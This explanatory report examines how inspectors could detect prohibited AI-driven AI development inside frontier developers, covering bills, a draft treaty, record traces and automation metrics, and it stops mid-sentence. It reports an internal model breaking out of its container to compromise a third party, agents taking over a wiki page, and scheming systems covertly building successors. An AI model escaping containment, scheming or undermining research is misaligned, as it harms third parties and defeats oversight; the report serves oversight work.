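# Detecting prohibited AI-driven AI development inside frontier developers

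## Why the use of AI to build AI is hard to see from outside

AI-driven AI development is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. Most of it happens inside frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff hand programming, experiments and a growing part of the analysis to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, for instance by writing and running code.

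Several proposals would ban or cap the use of AI to build AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons for concern. People may understand and control less of the research as AI systems do more of it, and faster progress leaves everyone less time to react. Whoever enforced a ban or cap would have to detect breaches on company machines, often involving models that nobody outside the company has used.

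### The steps of AI research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, divides AI research and development into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. It lists more than sixty tasks across these stages. Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Progress has been uneven across the stages.

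People still make most of the decisions. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with its model Claude had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other occasions, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

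Automation has gone furthest in coding, and AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Agents elsewhere also build training material. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error.

Agents can also run experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. Humans had picked the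 problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Training runs need constant monitoring, and agents have also taken over chores here that once took up much of researchers' time. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and it confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would have taken a person two to three days. Toner and colleagues describe researchers using language models on a massive scale in the analysis stage to filter training data and grade solutions.

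At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The division between human and AI control may be shifting at Google DeepMind, where agents already control part of the computing resources that go into the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

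### Internal deployment and recursive self-improvement

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the term more narrowly, for systems available only to their developer. The wider meaning suits detection better because a developer can use both released and unreleased models for prohibited research.

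Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. An Anthropic test shows one step of this loop on a small scale. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Even so, faster training code allows more experiments on the same chips, which can lead to a better next model, which is then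 given the same task.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a small set-up in which an agent runs in a loop by itself. According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the agent modifies code, trains a model, looks for what to improve, keeps or discards the change, and starts over.

People disagree about whether anything of this kind already counts as RSI. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has said that RSI "in the broadest sense" is already happening, a remark reported in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Anthropic itself reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Experts also disagree about whether the gains will compound or run into a bottleneck such as compute (the stock of AI chips and the processing they do).

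### What a release exposes and internal use does not

When a developer releases a model publicly, outsiders can study it. Customers can test it through an app or programming interface, and independent testers run their own trials. The developer also publishes documentation, some of which describes work inside the company. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 explains how the company surveyed its own researchers about their productivity. But even a release mainly shows what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems are speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

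An internal model lacks even these outside users and testers. It may also run with different safeguards and wider permissions than anything the company sells, so a related public model is a poor guide to its behavior. Outsiders learn some of what they know from accidents. Field recounts how, in July 2026, an internal-only OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised a third party. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. Prohibited research that stayed inside the company's own systems would not create an outside victim who could report it.

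Internal use also has no launch date. In January 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which criticised a safety practice centred on tests before public release. Such a test comes too late to prevent internal misuse if staff have already been using the model for months. METR added that companies were developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and revision before it released GPT-4. Under some laws, a regulator's powers begin only at release, so a regulator with such powers would have had no occasion to ask about those months.

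Permitted work is also hard to tell apart from forbidden work. An agent that speeds up training code for a safety study uses the same tools, and much the same skills, as one that speeds up training of the next flagship model. The same chips can also be used for either. OpenAI published a clear example after it restricted work on Astra, a new model with possibly critical hacking abilities, on August 7, 2026. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had held roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone monitoring only the overall load on those chips would have seen almost no change, even though the company had moved a substantial share of them to other models.

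Some AI research needs very little compute. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors used about $18,000 of it, which is less than three days of spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use at OpenAI, who uses more than $7,000 of tokens a day at public prices. Monitoring only large computing jobs would miss a project of this size. Ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones, and a company that wants to turn its discoveries into a frontier model must eventually pay for a large training run, but the agents will have done the research by then. Small experiments are also easier to hide than training runs, which Anthropic has described as "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

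Each company holds the records that could show how it uses AI to build AI. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. They offer mundane reasons for the gaps: companies have little incentive to collect the data, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to share whatever helps them attract investment. When a company does publish, readers often cannot check the underlying evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which were public.

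Later that year METR had much closer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen staff interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers cannot follow most of the steps that led to them.

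A milder case is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, whose public version said that the acceleration of its research had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and judged it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public statement was consistent with this but omitted how close to 2 the company thought it was.

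Finally, the work changes faster than anyone reports on it. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human one, so a report on the spring quarter would already have been badly out of date. Models also arrive faster than outsiders review them. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts four Gemini 4 variants between October 13 and November 18. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July 15. METR published that view on November 5, sixteen weeks later.

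### Whether the strongest systems will stay inside

Most of the above describes a delay, in which companies use a model internally before selling it. Stix and colleagues, who wrote the first long treatment of internal deployment in April 2025, argue that some systems might never be sold. They reason that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the company that makes them, where their most valuable use is to automate the company's scarcest labour, its own AI researchers. That work produces better systems and extends the company's lead, which gives it more reason to stay quiet and to sell less of its best technology to rivals.

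According to the primer, two dangers follow. A company could use a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to develop its successors without anyone noticing. AI development inside a company could also speed up so quickly that the company gained enormous power before governments knew it was happening. The primer recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, control who may use a model and for what, set up bodies to oversee internal deployment, share key facts with selected government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies.

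Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much is unknown about how companies deploy models internally, and their case rests more on predicting what companies will do from their motives than on evidence of what they have done. Some later evidence supports their account of the motive. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before it was generally available, and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six months. But OpenAI then released Astra, as one would expect from a company that also needs customers.

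AI researchers are divided along the same lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found participants through relevant publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

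Seventeen of the 25 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected them to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between.

Participants gave reasons for companies both to keep AI systems internal and to release them. In twelve transcripts, they said that companies would not want to help competitors. In ten, they cited scarce compute, because a chip that is serving customers cannot do research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace a million dollars of researchers' salaries. Participants in ten transcripts also saw a financial reason to release systems, because companies that must raise billions every year have to show investors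 a product. A few participants doubted that any company could keep such secrets for long, because of staff changing employers, espionage and rivals making the same discoveries independently.

A company could keep its strongest model private and sell a distilled one, a smaller and cheaper model trained to imitate it. The documentation and outside tests released with the distilled model would not cover the stronger one, which matters more for detection.

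The sample was not random, and only 25 of 182 said yes. Field developed the interview codes alone, no second person checked them, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions on deployment. The interviews took place a year before OpenAI's agents did more work than its staff. They are decent evidence that people close to the work take permanent internal use seriously, but they do little to show how likely it is.

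### The logs that agents leave

In one respect, however, AI-driven research is easier to reconstruct than human research. A human researcher can think of an idea and discuss it with colleagues without leaving any record until the code appears. An agent works through text and software, so the company's systems can store the whole exchange, from the request it receives to the commands it issues.

OpenAI used records of its researchers' coding agents to sort the agents' output by Epoch AI's six stages and track the mix from January to August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated at first, while technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably later. It also used an automated classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded and how often people had to step in. Nobody could produce a comparable account of what several hundred human researchers thought about over the same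 period.

Colleagues also see less of some researchers' work than they used to. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. When a researcher asked for help in these ways, a colleague learned what they were working on. When a researcher asks an agent instead, the agent's log may be the only record, and the company decides whether to keep it.

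The LessWrong essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a company lacks full visibility into its internal AI use unless it specifically says otherwise. The essay recommends that companies at least log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on anything worrying. Even OpenAI's figures cover most but not all agent use, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Anthropic also acknowledges gaps in its system for attributing code to Claude.

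## What an inspector would have to prove, and where the traces lie

An inspector with every agent log in a company would still need a rule to check them against. The current proposals forbid different things, so a record that shows whether a company complied with one may be of little use for another.

A rule must also make clear what it prohibits. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. If the law doesn't settle these questions, an inspector can document all of this work and still be unable to prove a breach.

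### A federal ban

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that changes its own central goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved it. A new agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and companies would need its licence to train or deploy models. Each of these labs would also have to host independent auditors who reported directly to the agency.

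To prove a breach of the ban on self-improvement, an inspector would have to show that an AI system did a piece of research or engineering, that the result went into a more capable model, and that the agency had not approved it. The inspector can check for approval in the agency's own files and can often find evidence of the AI's work in agent logs. Showing that the work went into a more capable model is harder. Anthropic's speed test, for example, produces logs of Claude rewriting training code, but the code trains only a small model. To show that a similar rewrite had gone into a successor, the inspector would need the launch record of the successor's training run, which should identify the exact version of the code it used.

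A model's change to its own shutdown controls would be easier to prove. The inspector would need dated copies of the settings from before and after the change, and the identity of the account that made it.

The bill would also protect the evidence by imposing criminal penalties on employees who disabled logging, safeguards, kill switches or containment systems. A gap in the logs could then support a separate case if the inspector could show that a person, rather than a malfunction, had stopped the logging.

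### A compute cap and a waiting period in California

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for strengthening California's AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more safety incidents, prepare verified shutdown plans and be more open about automated AI research. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

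The announcement describes RSI as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. To prove exactly that, an inspector would have to show that no human contributed to the design, and one meeting note recording a researcher's suggestion could defeat the case. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

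State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more measurable rule on December 7. His Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power a company devotes to recursive self-improvement, and would make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but the article does not name them. The bill's sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of models in development and failing to disclose this promptly.

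Companies would also publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. The reports would show how each company divides its compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would apply. The first Focal News article presents them as standing requirements. Data Governance Signal reports that the emergency office could set compute limits or delay internal deployment only after regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) also describes a power that depends on findings, to be used when AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' control of their systems. If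 the bill works this way, the state will have to justify a limit before any company can break it, and will need evidence about the speed of research across the industry.

Once a cap is in force, an inspector would have to prove what fraction of the compute a company used in the period went to self-improvement. The inspector would need workload records to establish the amount used for self-improvement, and chip inventories, rental contracts and usage records to establish the total. A company could cheat on either figure. Suppose the cap is 10% and a company uses 12 of its 100 units of compute for self-improvement. It can appear to comply by relabelling two of the 12 as safety work, or by reporting a total of 120.

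The evaluators would need to see the individual workloads behind the totals in the monthly reports. The reports would count work led by people and work done by agents in the same research and development category, so a company could exceed the cap without any change in the published split.

For the waiting period, the inspector has to establish when the model came into existence and when someone first used it for the restricted purpose. The first date should appear in the timestamp of the saved model file, and the second in access logs and the records of each agent session, if they identify the model. The inspector would need complete logs to prove compliance, but only one early session to prove a breach. Companies could also dispute the starting date, because training produces many saved versions and staff may keep adjusting a model after the main run ends.

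Lorica discusses proposals that would instead require three to nine months of public deployment before a company could use a model for internal research. Outsiders could then see when public deployment began, but the date of first internal use would remain in the company's records. Lorica doubts that the requirement would achieve its purpose, since some dangers may appear only when a model can reach a company's research tools and training systems, and it never has that access when customers use it.

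State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill that would pause RSI development, which would raise much the same problems of proof as Khanna's ban. Another McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously, and they could collect evidence while the work was going on.

### Research restrictions in a draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to stop countries from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and the research that makes training more effective.

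The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents) outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. An inspector could therefore prove most violations of the upper limit from the number of chips, how they were used and for how long.

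The research restrictions have no such number. They cover work that advances AI towards superintelligence or endangers the treaty's verification system, such as methods for training a model across many scattered sites. An inspector would have to prove what a project was meant to find out. Research plans, experiment code, results, prompts to agents and interviews with the people involved could show this. In one respect this is easier than enforcing the American bills, because the inspector does not have to work out whether a person or an AI system ran a prohibited experiment. It is prohibited either way.

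Compute monitoring helps little with this part of the treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half of what the treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the computation at which a training run would need approval.

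### The traces each step leaves

Scher gives meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads as examples of records that inspectors could request, and these come from different points in the research process. The table lists the main traces by Epoch AI's six stages. Its last column is based on how such record systems ordinarily work, not on tests inside AI companies.

| Research step | Records that arise | Who holds them | How easily they are lost or altered |
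|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | Meeting notes, planning documents, chat messages, requests to agents | Developer; participants' own notes and memories | Very easily. Spoken decisions may leave no record, and chat systems may delete old messages automatically |
| Designing studies and systems | Design documents, research proposals, agent transcripts | Developer; an outside supplier if the agents use its models | Easily. The developer can shorten storage periods or leave some tools unlogged |
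| Building code and datasets | Version histories, code reviews, data-generation logs | Developer; sometimes a code-hosting company or data contractor | With some effort. Administrators can rewrite a history, but an older copy elsewhere will expose the change |
| Running training and tests | Job schedules, launch settings, saved models, chip-use and power readings, bills | Developer; cloud provider; electricity supplier | Labels are easy to falsify. The total for a large run is hard to hide if another firm measures it, but a small run can disappear into it |
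| Analysing results | Experiment trackers, charts, notebooks, test scores | Developer | Easily. Staff can overwrite notebooks and delete failed runs |
| Communicating results | Internal memos, release approvals, papers, model documentation | Developer; every recipient; the public after release | Published copies last. Internal memos are hard to erase once many people have them |

The records that best explain why work was done are often the easiest to lose. A customer can't easily alter a cloud provider's bill, but the bill shows only that chips were running. A planning note might show that the job was meant to improve the next flagship model, if someone wrote one and the company kept it.

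An inspector can partly solve this problem by comparing records from separate systems. A large training run should appear in the job schedule, the code history, the storage system that holds the saved model, and the bill. To hide the run, a company would have to change all of these records consistently, including any that another firm holds. But a conversation in which an agent suggests a better training method may exist in only one log.

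Inspectors also have to reach the records in time. If a company deletes agent transcripts after 30 days, an evaluator who starts work when the monthly report arrives will find the earliest ones gone. A reporting law therefore needs to make companies keep records long enough for the checks that follow.

### Declared developers and covert projects

These records are useful only if the inspector knows whose they are and can demand them. Scher, who also works at MIRI, considers three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project that has excellent security, possibly uses secret data centers, and may be unknown to the authorities. The second is an established organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that is highly skilled at AI development, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or other researcher with few resources, perhaps motivated by ideology.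 Scher expects such people to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a fundamentally new approach.

The paper lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with them. Eight target covert projects, twelve monitor declared high-risk organisations, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is training researchers in the rules, which may discourage violations but does not detect them.

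Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering rank highest against covert projects. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated methods, especially AI review of code and monitoring of what people and agents ask models to do. Scher also highlights checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods. Recordkeeping with disclosure on request ranks tenth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations because it provides weaker evidence than resident auditors, though companies would probably accept it more readily. That rank understates its importance, because an automated reviewer can examine only the code and logs that a company has kept.

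Whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements could begin fairly soon. Some of the most useful methods, those that verify what chips are doing, need substantial research first.

The ranking differs between the two settings because the inspector starts with different knowledge and powers. With a declared developer, the inspector knows the offices, staff and main computing sites and can require the company to produce records, but must establish that those records are complete and correctly labeled. With a covert project, investigators must first discover that it exists, through informants, intercepted communications, hiring, or purchases and rentals of chips. Better code review doesn't help them find a hidden data center, and an intelligence report that a company owns a large cluster adds little if the company has already declared it.

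Khanna's and Becker's bills focus on a few well-known companies, so their enforcers would mainly need methods for declared developers. A treaty would also need methods for undeclared ones, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

Automating AI research makes covert projects harder to find. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for authorities to watch. Once AI systems can do the research, a covert project may need chips but few experts, so fewer people could report it. Inside a declared company, automation could help the inspector, because agents leave logs and closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring employees.

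A declared company can also have a covert project. Its staff might run a few prohibited experiments on unreported rented chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s. The company would be more likely to be caught if it then used the results in a large training run on its declared chips, where inspectors could read the code and ask where an unfamiliar method had come from.

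## Measuring how much of the research AI systems do

If a rule limits how much research a declared developer may hand to AI systems, an inspector must measure that share, and the result depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a researcher decides to test a new training method and spends an hour explaining it to an agent. The agent then works for nine hours and writes 950 of the project's 1,000 lines of code. It has done 95% of the work measured in lines and 90% measured in hours, but it made none of the decisions about what to study.

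Toner and colleagues write that some observers see the growing use of AI inside companies as evidence that fully automated research is on its way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. High counts of lines of code or hours are compatible with both views.

### The share of code

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines that reached production and it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's part, because the attribution system has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

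At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. This figure covers all of Google, which writes a lot of software unrelated to AI research.

Anthropic also measures output per person, and its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises Claude's share of the code without replacing human work. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken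 a person four years.

AI's share of code can rise from almost nothing to four fifths while people write as much as before, so Anthropic's two figures together do not even show that people write less code. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them handwritten, would merge 800 in mid-2026. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 would remain, some of them produced by automatic tools. Some staff clearly do write less, including one who said that about five months had passed since they last wrote any code.

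The share of code written by AI also reveals little about who directs the work. Suppose the agent in the opening example starts choosing the training method too, and the researcher only approves it. The agent's share of the code stays at 95%, although an AI system now makes the decision that matters most to a ban. A researcher who dictates every step keeps control even if the agent writes all the code.

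Google DeepMind has published a figure that comes closer to measuring who directs the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This percentage is based on the number of changes, each of which may contain one line or thousands. It also depends on what counts as steering, since a person might redesign the whole change or type a short correction. The lab could truthfully describe the same code as mostly AI-written or mostly human-steered, and under a ban it would have good reason to prefer the second description.

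### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. They sort the metrics by how a company would collect the data. They also judge how sensitive each one is, based on what it could reveal to competitors, attackers or the public.

| Group | Metric | What the company records | Sensitivity |
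|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI research tests | Scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Low |
| Experiments | Comparison with people | Results of AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches an AI system under instructions to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How readily AI systems deceive, cheat or sabotage | Low to moderate |
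| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of their AI use and productivity gains | Low |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | What part AI played in major research choices | High |
| Operations | Researcher time | Hours spent on each kind of activity | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Moderate to high |
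| Operations | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Distribution of compute | Compute used for each activity, including internal agents | High |
| Organisation | Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | Moderate |
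| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high |

Half of these measures would do little to prove a breach. Red-teaming, misalignment tests, retrospectives and incident counts measure how well people control AI systems, not how much research the systems do. Test scores show what a model could do, whether or not the company uses it for research. A gain in compute efficiency may come from human ideas, better data or a larger training run.

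The other seven measure use inside the company more directly. Staff surveys are the easiest to run, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce around 4 times as much as they would without any AI model. Anthropic expects the true effect to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues add that staff may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

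Headcount is also an ambiguous measure of automation. A company that needs fewer researchers may have replaced some with AI systems. But people can become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a company might automate most of its research while still hiring. The distribution of compute is a more promising measure, but it depends on a workable method of sorting computing jobs by purpose.

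Because several of these metrics are sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments create confidential reporting systems, perhaps using industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would help a government follow the pace of automation, but an enforcer would need each company's own figures to identify which one had broken a rule.

### Decisions and permissions

A company can find out who directs its research by surveying the people who approve it. The metric for high-stakes decisions covers choices such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or deploying a model. Staff would record whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial its involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. The company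 could add these questions to its existing approval process for major decisions.

This metric comes closest to measuring what a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent. It would cover the agents that, according to Radar Digital, control part of the compute for the next Gemini models, which a count of code would miss. But companies would resist sharing the answers because they would expose company strategy and how decisions are made.

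The survey answers would also be easy to distort. A manager who accepts an agent's plan unchanged can report that the agent provided "analysis" rather than a recommendation that was adopted. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI involvement. A company could also split one large decision into several that each look too minor for the survey. An inspector could check a sample of answers by comparing the agent's original recommendation in its log with the memo people signed.

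The amount of text an agent writes is a poor substitute for this survey. Planning accounts for very little of what OpenAI's agents write, but plans are short. An agent can recommend scaling up an experiment in one sentence and then need thousands of lines of code to build it.

A permission list states what AI systems are allowed to do, whether or not they have done it. For each action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, the company states what human review the agent needs, if any, and notes important exceptions. Companies that use agents for research must already make these choices, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list current. An attacker could use a detailed list to find weak spots. A general statement, such as that agents cannot change production code on their own, reveals less but is harder to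 check.

The obvious way to game the permission list is to require human approval without meaningful review. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, cites a call by international scientists for a red line against AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If one employee approves 200 agent-designed experiments in an hour, each gets an average of 18 seconds of attention, but the permission list will still correctly record that a person approved them all. Inspectors would therefore need the times of approvals and the actual access settings as well as the written policy.

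### Researchers' time and agents' time

Another approach is to measure how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. Some categories cover research itself, including writing code, designing experiments, analysing results and attending meetings. Others cover prompting AI agents, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category and track them over months. A large shift from doing research to instructing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation.

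The totals are not especially sensitive, but a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's priorities, and employees may object to software that monitors their screens. The software also does not capture thinking done away from the computer. Its categories can overlap, too. A researcher who types an experimental plan into an agent's prompt is both designing an experiment and directing an AI system, so a company that wanted to report little automation could count all such time as design.

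Even an honest record of people's time leaves out the hours that agents work overnight. OpenAI's measure of agent runtime includes those hours. It found 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, so agents accounted for about 76% of all hours. But an hour counts the same whether the agent succeeds or fails, and one person can run many agents at once. In a separate report on agent use across the company, OpenAI found that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users often ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

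According to the same OpenAI report, the average engineer there generates 99% of their output tokens with Codex, the company's coding agent, rather than with ChatGPT. This figure shows which OpenAI product engineers use, not how much of their work AI does.

### Capital share

A company can also measure automation through its spending. As AI systems take over tasks from people, compute should account for more of the research budget and salaries for less. Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research and development as:

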